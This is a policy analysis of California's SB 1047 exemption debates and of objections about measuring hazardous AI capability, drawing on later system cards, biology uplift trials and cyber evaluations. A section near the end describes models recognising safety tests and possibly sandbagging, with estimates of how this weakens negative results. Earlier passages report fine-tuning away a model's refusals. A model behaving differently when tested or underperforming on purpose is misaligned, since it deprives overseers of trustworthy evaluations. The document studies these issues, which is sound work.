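The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce argued that the procedure would make it impossible to train a frontier model at all. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted its argument in the analysis for the hearing of 2 April. Set out in steps, the argument was:

1. A developer may not start training a covered model until it has determined that the model will have no hazardous capability.
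2. A developer can determine this only by testing the model, and it cannot test a model before training it.
3. Therefore no developer can lawfully train a covered model.

The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22". The conclusion follows from the premises, and the objection would have been very strong if both premises had been true.

The committee replied that a developer could train a model without a positive finding. The bill required the developer to determine whether it could make one, and the committee expected most developers to answer no because these models were so powerful. A developer that answered no had to put the safeguards in place before training.

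The rest of the bill supports the committee's reading. One list of duties applied before "initiating training of a covered model" that did not have a positive safety determination. Another clause required tests once the training of such a model was complete. Neither provision could have applied if training a model without that determination had been illegal.

The coalition's argument fails because training never depended on a positive safety determination, so the committee did not have to show that anyone could judge an untrained model. The coalition was mostly right that a developer needs a trained model to test. The comparison rule was an exception, but it could not help the company training the most capable model in the world.

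The coalition could have made a better argument from the clause that prohibited training while an unreasonable risk remained, because that clause did require a developer to judge the risk before the model existed. However, the clause differed from the rule the coalition described. A developer could start training unless the risk was unreasonable with its safeguards in place, and did not have to prove that the model would be safe. A company that kept the weights on secure servers and tested the model before giving outsiders access would usually have had a good case that training alone posed little risk. The clause might have been a serious obstacle to a model expected to be far more capable than any before it, especially if the company's security was poor. That restriction on dangerous training would have been deliberate, and most training runs could have gone ahead.

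The Chamber repeated the argument in June, with "reasonable assurance" in place of the older wording. The argument was weaker by then, because developers no longer had to consider the exemption before training. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber at length and agreed that the exemption put developers in "an impossible position". The Senate committee had read the bill more accurately than the Assembly committee, which did not discuss the change from "shall" to "may" or the developer's opportunity to claim the exemption after training.

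### The abolition on 20 June

The Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption completely. One of the committee's two reasons was that it was confusing to make developers assess a model "before it exists". This timing problem could have justified deleting the comparison rule or delaying every claim until the end of training, but it did not justify abolishing the exemption for finished models that had passed their tests, since those models already existed.

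The committee's other reason was that SB 1047 treated advanced models above a certain compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

The strength of this reason depends on the threshold's purpose. Wiener had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring that it marked the point where developers should begin testing for hazardous capabilities. Models of that size would be larger than any that existed, and nobody could rule out that they were dangerous without testing them. On this view, a large amount of compute is a reason to investigate a model, and it makes sense to lift the duties if the investigation finds no hazardous capabilities.

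In the same analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations might "end up being completely harmless" and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years. The exemption let each developer make that judgment for its own model, but the committee wanted a public body to make it for all models of a given size, by raising the compute threshold starting in 2027.

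That difference suggests a better argument for abolition than either of the committee's own. The committee described the exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify", and a developer had a strong commercial interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute had already told the Senate committee that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework". The institute was arguing for independent audits of safety protocols, but its objection applied even more to the exemption, because a company that exempted its own model was excused from the protocol itself. The penalty of perjury and the rule on unreasonable exemptions would have punished some abuses, but mostly after the company had released the model. The Assembly committee's amendments made independent audits compulsory from 2028.

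The amendments also closed an accidental exemption. The bill had placed most duties on developers of original models and few on developers of derivatives, which included unmodified copies. The committee noticed that a developer could therefore train a model, copy it to other hardware and claim that the copy was exempt from most duties. The new text made the developer responsible for both the covered model and the derivatives under its control.

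One supporter of the bill, who had expected the first models above the threshold to be harmless, complained that abolishing the exemption would probably make compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. Companies behind the frontier would lose most, because they could no longer avoid the duties by showing in advance that their model was weaker than an exempt one. The supporter still thought the bill would probably do more good than harm.

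The complaint about cost was right in principle, although the amount is uncertain. A developer of a harmless model would now need a protocol, a shutdown capability, yearly certifications and eventually an audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not consider these duties onerous, since developers already claimed to carry out similar assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Companies that already did this would have had little extra testing to pay for. A developer of a weaker model might have planned far less testing, but would already have been spending more than $100 million on computing power.

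The claim that abolishing the exemption did nothing for safety is more doubtful, because developers' tests can miss dangerous capabilities. If the tests were always right, the claim would be true, since a shutdown procedure does not make a model safer if the model cannot help cause a critical harm. But under the exemption, one mistaken result removed nearly all the protections. Without it, a developer that underestimated its model would still have had to guard the weights, be able to shut the model down and report any theft. It would also have had to review its protocol every year as the model's capabilities changed, which matters because tools and methods that appear after a release can make an old model more dangerous. Abolition therefore gave some protection against mistakes, but it also imposed the duties on every harmless model.

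The committee could have achieved much of this with a narrower amendment that kept an exemption for models that passed an independent audit, but left the duties to secure the weights and report incidents in force for all covered models. The committee did not consider that option in its analysis.

### What took the exemption's place

From 20 June, the bill required every developer of a covered model to put the safeguards in place before training, and to assess the model for critical harm before using or releasing it. It still prohibited release while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

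The earlier text had required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model in those circumstances. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection consulted a dictionary and worried that this might only require a developer to try its best not to release the model. The committee's amendments changed the wording to "shall not" and deleted the clause that prohibited training at an unreasonable risk. After 20 June, the bill no longer had any rule that could stop a developer from starting to train a model because of what the model might be able to do.

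The amendments also created a small circular requirement. The developer had to assess the model "before using" it, but it could hardly do so without running the model, which is a use. A court would surely have found a way around this. The California Legislature's final text fixed the wording by exempting uses exclusively related to "the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" or to legal compliance.

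The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The table shows how the standard changed, and what it applied to in each version.

| Text (2024) | Standard | What the developer had to show or do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | For the exemption: rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one |
| 5 June | "Provide reasonable assurance" | For the exemption: show that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one |
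| 20 June | "Reasonable assurance" | In the protocol: show that following it would prevent a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Final text | "Reasonable care" | Take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model, to test for the risk and to put safeguards in place |

The first three standards concerned how sure a developer could be about its model, while reasonable care concerned how the developer behaved. A company that ran the best tests available and hired good outside experts, but still got unclear results, might have been unable to give reasonable assurance that its model posed no unreasonable risk. It could still have shown reasonable care, because it had done everything a sensible developer would do.

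This made the protocol easier to defend in court, but a company that had taken every precaution still could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained. In June, the ban on release had concerned the risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The California Legislature's summary of the final bill describes a risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable one. Under the June wording, a developer might have had to withhold a model merely because it was able to help with an attack, while the later wording let the developer also consider how likely it was that anyone would use it that way.

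TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, had suggested some of the August changes. The amendments also ended the threat of perjury. Developers would instead submit statements of compliance to the Attorney General, which TechRepublic noted did not have the same legal weight. The threat had made most sense when a developer's own certification could release it from the bill's duties. Without the exemption, a false statement would not have released a developer from those duties, although it could still have misled the Attorney General about the developer's compliance.

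The final text strengthened other checks. It required a developer to publish its protocol, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and to let the Attorney General see the full version on request. The developer had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, two years earlier than the June amendments had required. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the developer had to keep its tests and their results for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards.

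What counts as reasonable care depends on the danger, so a developer with good evidence that its model could not help cause a critical harm would have needed few safeguards against misuse and could have published the weights. It would still have had to write and publish the protocol, keep the test records and pay for the yearly audit.

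## The objection that hazardous capability could not be measured

Critics of SB 1047 argued that developers could not find out whether a model had a hazardous capability, and so could not honestly claim the exemption. The objection combined four claims: that the harm a model does depends on the world as well as on the model, that nobody can forecast a model's specific capabilities before training it, that a model may fail a test and still have the capability, and that researchers had no accepted standards for such tests in 2024. The bill addressed some of these claims much better than others, so they need separate answers.

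Deleting the term "hazardous capability" on 20 June did not resolve the objection, because assessing whether a model could cause or enable a critical harm raised the same measurement problems.

### Harm depends on the world as well as the model

Within days of the bill's introduction, the policy analyst Dean Ball raised this point in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball described a hacker with poor English who poses as the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and asks a language model for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. Ball tried the request on GPT-4, which wrote the email. The hacker would only have to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address.

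Whether such an email causes $500 million of damage depends on how well the plant is protected. A developer cannot inspect the plant, let alone every other piece of critical infrastructure, and the request itself looks innocent. *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a shorter version of the argument. Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

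In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the research company Answer.AI, similarly compared a model to a word processor, calculator or web browser. He described all of these as general-purpose software whose creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. In June, he added in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that a model's weights are only a list of numbers and can do nothing until somebody builds them into a running system. He wanted the law to regulate deployed systems, because people can test how those behave in practice.

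SB 1047 did not make developers guarantee that nobody would misuse their models, though these arguments would defeat a law that did. The bill's comparison clause excluded help that people could easily get without a covered model. The word processor fails this comparison because a criminal could use a different one. The phishing email also fails because a fluent accomplice or an older model could write it. Ball noted that the bill's compute threshold might not cover GPT-4. If it didn't, GPT-4 would not be a covered model, so a later model that wrote the same email would add nothing.

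Howard was right that weights do nothing by themselves. But the definition concerned what people could use a model to do, and a developer can test this before release by building a system around the weights. Regulating only deployed systems would also have left a gap for open-weight models, because the person who deploys a dangerous system may be the attacker.

Even after these replies, the objection is partly right. A developer can test a model against a network with a stated level of security, much as a carmaker crashes a car into a standard barrier. The test shows what the model can do to that network, but estimating the dollar damage it could do elsewhere still takes guesswork. That damage also depends on defenses, which can change after the test. If every water company replaced passwords with physical security keys, a model that excelled at stealing passwords would become less dangerous.

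### Forecasting before training

Ball accepted that developers can forecast a model's scores on fairly coarse benchmarks with reasonable certainty. But Ball denied that they can forecast every specific capability, because models often develop abilities during training that nobody predicted. A company might correctly expect its next model to do better on a general science exam but not know whether the model could work out why a virus culture had failed.

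The bill mostly avoided the need to forecast a model's capabilities, because a developer could train the model under safeguards and test it afterwards. The "catch-22" argument failed for the same reason. Developers needed a forecast only to claim an exemption before training and to comply with the rule against training a model when the risk was unreasonable. A rough forecast would often have been enough to comply with that rule.

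### What a failed test proves

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses to answer, or because the testers phrased the task badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Ball thought the difficulty was greatest for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can switch off its safety features. He asked what it would mean to "reasonably exclude" misuse of such a model.

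Howard gave an example of how little computation it can take to modify a model. Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, answered questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang in line with the Chinese government's positions and called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. Other developers then fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time to produce Dolphin. Dolphin's answers described Taiwan's disputed status and estimated that China had detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Howard concluded that a few hours on one modest computer can entirely change how any model behaves.

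The standard of proof was one answer to this claim. From 5 June the standard was reasonable assurance, which did not require a developer to prove that no test could ever find the capability.

Easy modification also helps testers. If anyone can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, its developer can do so too, and the bill's rule on outside experts required the developer to take such changes into account. In the Qwen example, the original model had probably already learned the facts, since 0.03 percent of the training time is too little to teach it much that is new. A tester who removed the censorship first would have found them. But no test in 2024 could settle whether, two years later, a determined group might add knowledge the model never had or use a better method of fine-tuning discovered after the release.

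### Standards in 2024

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, raised the problem of standards in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). Leading researchers disagreed about which harms models might cause and which protections would be appropriate, so Ng asked how an ordinary team of developers could certify its answers under penalty of perjury. He also feared that a prosecutor might, years later, persuade a jury that safeguards that had seemed sensible at the time were unreasonable. Ng's letter discusses the bill's $100 million threshold and its duty to analyse critical harms, so he was criticising the text after the June amendments.

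Developers did have tests by then. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make dangerous weapons, and committed the company to stricter safeguards for any model that reached them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). The British government had also begun testing leading models. Its *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025) describes two years of tests in areas including biology, chemistry, cyber security and autonomous behaviour.

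This shows that the work was possible, but it doesn't fully answer Ng. Each company had chosen its own tests and thresholds, and SB 1047 likewise let each developer write its own pass mark into its protocol. A developer could therefore comply without an official standard, but it could not know whether a court would later accept its pass mark. That uncertainty was a real drawback for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

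### Safeguards for models that developers could not clear

Since 2025, developers have repeatedly had to decide how to handle a model when tests showed neither that it was dangerous nor that it was safe. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if, as Anthropic explained, the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Early versions of SB 1047 similarly applied their duties unless the developer could rule out the danger.

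The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most of the tests were about biology. A summary of the model's *System card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, lists several kinds:

- trials of how much the model helped people with the steps of acquiring a biological weapon;
- red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model;
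- virology problems, some of them involving images;
- questions about biological weapons;
- attempts to get past the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Anthropic did not conclude from these tests that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it wrote, in a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible in the way it had been for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, including software that screens requests and answers for help with such weapons. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not need them.

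The two decisions count against the strongest form of the objection, that no test could ever clear a model. Anthropic had cleared every model before Opus 4, and it could still clear Sonnet 4. Clearing models became difficult as they approached the threshold. An exemption like the one in SB 1047 would have been easiest to justify for models far below the danger level, which were the models it was meant to cover.

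Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability. The company gives that rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and called its decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same explanation. The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and passing suspicious ones to experts for review. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

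These ratings did not prove that the models were dangerous, but an uncertain measurement can still produce a clear legal result. Under the April text of SB 1047, a developer in this position could not have claimed the exemption and would have had to keep its safeguards in place. The uncertainty would have raised costs for developers of models that were in fact harmless, but they could still have complied with the law.

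### The laboratory trial of 2025

Most of these tests measure a model's answers, but the definition of hazardous capability depended on what people could do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, using what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

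The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. These included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, two of the models whose developers had been unable to rule out hazardous capability.

The five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. They received no instructions for the experiments and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

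The main result was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6 percent of those without it (5 of 76). The difference was not statistically significant.

The more detailed results were somewhat better for the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

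The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, apparently because watching someone handle cells taught them things that written advice did not.

The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group completed them that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

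Other features of the design could have distorted the result in either direction. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and kept the tasks separate, while a real attacker would have to obtain equipment and combine the steps. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study outside the sessions and used models that have since been surpassed. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

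For a law like SB 1047, the trial's most useful feature is its control group, which shows how difficult the work is without the models. The control group had no AI models at all, whereas the baseline in the bill's February text included models too weak for the bill to cover. If "significantly more difficult" meant that success had to be at least twice as likely with the model, the estimate of 1.4 falls short, but the interval extends well past 2. A developer could not have used this trial to prove that its model was hazardous, and would have had trouble using it to show that the model was not.

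*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. The exception was a set of long virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well. A developer that relied only on such tests would have reported a large effect, while the laboratory trial found a small and uncertain one. Both kinds of test are informative, but the listed harm was a weapon that caused mass casualties, and making one requires laboratory work as well as correct answers.

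### Judgment in the 2026 system cards

When announcing the third version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had been "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial, but found the results unclear and noted that more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

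Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company tested a model in that zone. Anthropic ran automated tests on several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score. This partly answers the complaint about failed tests, because the procedure is meant to find the most the model can do. However, the model did so well on many objective tests that they no longer gave useful information. Anthropic had to rely more on performance trends, experts and staff reports, which it described as inherently subjective.

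Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April, the company found it hard to be confident whether its model Mythos Preview had passed the lower threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not passed the higher one.

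By September the company was more definite about the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) states that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, a judgment the company held "with some uncertainty". Outside reviewers agreed about CB-2 but objected that the judgment depended heavily on subjective grading by a few experts. Only three experts had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reached the same two conclusions, partly because the new model still had several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

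Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a trial in which teams used the model for difficult research planning. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

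SB 1047's definition combined two questions that had different answers here. The model saved a great deal of time, which is what the comparison clause was about, but the plans it helped produce would probably not have worked. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it and doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance. Without a pass mark fixed beforehand, a company can keep describing each model as slightly better than the last. SB 1047 would have required developers without an exemption to set their pass mark before training.

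Developers have reached firmer conclusions about cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Testers can check directly whether an attack program breaks into a test system, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

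### Models that recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with real users, a problem that hardly figured in the 2024 debate. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test affects a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses the tools to review the record of a test, and a second system scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced an actual choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of the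 records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Such awareness could weaken a negative result. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test detects the capability 80 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability drops to about 5 percent. But if a model with the capability recognises the test and holds back half the time, the test detects it only 40 percent of the time, and the chance after a negative result is still about 13 percent. A positive result would be conclusive in both cases, because holding back cannot make a model succeed.

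The 43 percent figure, however, comes from tests of the model's behaviour, not its knowledge of biology. Recognising a capability test would spoil the result only if the model then performed worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Those findings predate the models of late 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limit of its assessment that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believed.

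A model's ability to recognise tests would probably have been a more serious problem under the final text of SB 1047 than under the original. Hazardous capability concerned what people could use a model to do, and a tester can look for that with a version that does not refuse requests. The final text also required developers to judge the risk that a model would cause a critical harm. For a model acting on its own, that risk depends on how it behaves in real use, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only when it detects one.

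### How the four claims have held up

The claim that harm depends on the world was correct, but it was mainly a criticism of the bill's drafting. Developers have since dealt with much of the problem by specifying the relevant circumstances in their thresholds. Anthropic specifies a user with a basic technical background for CB-1, and for CB-2 it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2023. One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is by developing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. SB 1047 did not specify the user's skill or the target's defences. Anthropic has also had the problem with general-purpose help that Mowshowitz foresaw in the bill. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave weapon-makers "significant help" by making them more productive, and it planned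 to revise its wording.

The forecasting claim has held up for specific capabilities. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's cyber skills as a striking leap over earlier models, and OpenAI reached its conclusion from test results and expert assessments only a day before announcing it in August. But companies can sometimes anticipate that their models will reach a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that models in the near future might need stricter safeguards, and it applied them to Opus 4. The claim was still a weak objection to SB 1047, because the bill let developers wait for the test results.

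The claim about failed tests has become stronger as models have improved. It was an exaggeration in 2024, when Anthropic could still rule out the danger for every model it had made. By 2026 the company's quick biology tests could no longer support a strong case that a model posed little risk. Models' ability to recognise tests may further weaken the evidence from negative results, though nobody has shown by how much.

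The claim about standards has only partly weakened. Developers can now draw on more tests, published thresholds, laboratory trials and a government institute with years of experience. But Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers", and companies still decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. Ng's worry about a jury would apply to a close case now almost as much as it did in 2024.

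It has generally been easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one, but the difference is much larger for cyberattacks than for biology. OpenAI was unable to rule out Critical cyber capability, and within weeks it announced a model that had it. Anthropic took sixteen months to go from doubts about Opus 4 to judging that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, and it still relied on indirect evidence. The limited duty exemption required developers to show that a model lacked hazardous capability. They could probably have done so for most models of 2024, but not for the leading models of 2026.

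## The objection that the harms were speculative

Critics who called SB 1047's harms speculative argued that the weapons and cyberattacks on the bill's list were imagined future threats, and that California had no good reason to legislate against them in 2024. This objection was different from doubts about the tests, because whether a capability exists is a separate question from how hard it is to measure.

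### The critics

The Chamber of Progress made the charge most bluntly, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", for which there was "no basis in reality". On a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the group added that developers would have to imagine every bad result of anyone's future use of their models.

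Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a more careful case in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. The evidence for misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes was ample, but she thought the bill largely ignored those harms. She also cited a July federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models for emerging risks but not to restrict them yet. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

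Wiener's August amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. She and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that the bill still put "speculative misuse" ahead of demonstrable misuse, such as scams. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) instead proposed to prevent chemical, biological and nuclear attacks with federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons.

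The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), another prominent opponent, had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. It did not dismiss the harms as fiction, but called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil" because making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. This argument is weak for the attackers who matter most, because a criminal statute does little to deter hackers who work for a foreign government. SB 1047 put duties on the developer, who could act before an attack.

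Andrew Ng called the hazardous-capability designation "unreasonable" in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate such applications rather than the underlying technology. But Ng took misuse seriously and wrote that nobody had worked out how to stop people from adapting a model to harmful uses, which is close to the opposite of the Chamber's position.

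The charge of speculation itself rests on three premises:

1. No model in 2024 had a hazardous capability.
2. Nothing showed that the next models would have one.
3. A legislature should wait for such evidence before it imposes duties.

### The replies

Wiener acknowledged to the Senate Judiciary Committee that, judging by tests that developers and independent auditors had run, current models did "not yet possess hazardous capabilities". But he argued that what he called warning signs suggested substantially larger models might have them.

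The main dispute was over the second premise. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) gave Lofgren evidence that was mostly expert judgment about biological weapons. One specialist who had tested a model intensively reported that such tools had gone from worthless to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected models to soon be able to create new pathogens. Wiener added that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had all identified AI help with such weapons as a possible danger.

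This was evidence of a trend, but Lofgren had good reason to call the science thin, because an expert's impression of a model is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial. A year later, Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with novices in a laboratory and found no significant effect.

Wiener also objected to the "science fiction" label, and wrote that his bill was not about scenarios like the film *Terminator*, whatever the truth about them. That was fair for most of the listed harms, which involved people misusing a model, but less fair for autonomous crime. In 2024, the Chamber's phrase about machines run amok was most persuasive against that category.

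The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the Chamber's claims were in "direct contrast" to what leading figures in AI had said in public. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed it. Both supported SB 1047, and Hinton told the committee that the risks were "very real".

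The committee's reply shows that legislators did not invent the threats, since the people building the models had raised them first. But their signatures are not evidence of what a model can do, and eminent researchers such as Ng opposed the bill.

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought that some catastrophic ones might emerge "within years, rather than decades". They expected that rejecting the bill would look more clearly mistaken within a year, after the next generation of models. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument fails because a company has to pay for the protocol, the tests and the yearly audit whether or not the danger exists.

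Lofgren and Eshoo cited a statistical study, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, as an example of sober analysis debunking excited reports about AI. The study attributed many apparent leaps in ability to how researchers had scored the models, and found that improvement was gradual when the models were scored differently. This weakens some claims about sudden danger, but it also helps Wiener's side, because if abilities grow gradually, a partial ability in today's model is a better guide to what a larger one will do.

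Wiener answered Lofgren's complaint about priorities by saying that the California legislature normally deals with one problem per bill. SB 1047 did not have to displace other AI bills. The legislature had started the session with more than 50 bills on AI and was still considering about 30, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions.

The third premise, that law should wait for evidence, is more a question of policy than of science. The committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. AI develops faster than policy, nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and models spread quickly. Waiting is riskiest with open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them.

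Acting early also has drawbacks, and a small chance of disaster does not justify every precaution. Suppose the bill's duties cost developers $20 million a year in total and would prevent one in five of the listed harms. The duties would be worth their cost if the chance of a $10 billion harm were at least 1 percent a year. For a $500 million harm, the bill's minimum, the chance would have to be at least 20 percent a year. The case for acting in 2024 therefore depended heavily on the largest harms, for which the evidence was weakest.

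Two features of the bill made it less risky to legislate before the harms were proven. Its testing duties would have produced some of the evidence that Lofgren wanted. The August amendments limited penalties to cases of actual or imminent harm, so developers would have paid for compliance but faced little risk of penalties if the harms never came. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote their letter as the amendments were being made and still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for the bill's core.

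### Cyber capability in tests

Later events allow a check on the second premise, but this requires distinguishing whether a model has shown a capability in a test, whether a harm has occurred, and whether a model made that harm significantly easier to cause. The record is most complete for cyberattacks.

Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them. AISI also had it attack The Last Ones, a simulated network representing a small and weakly defended company. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

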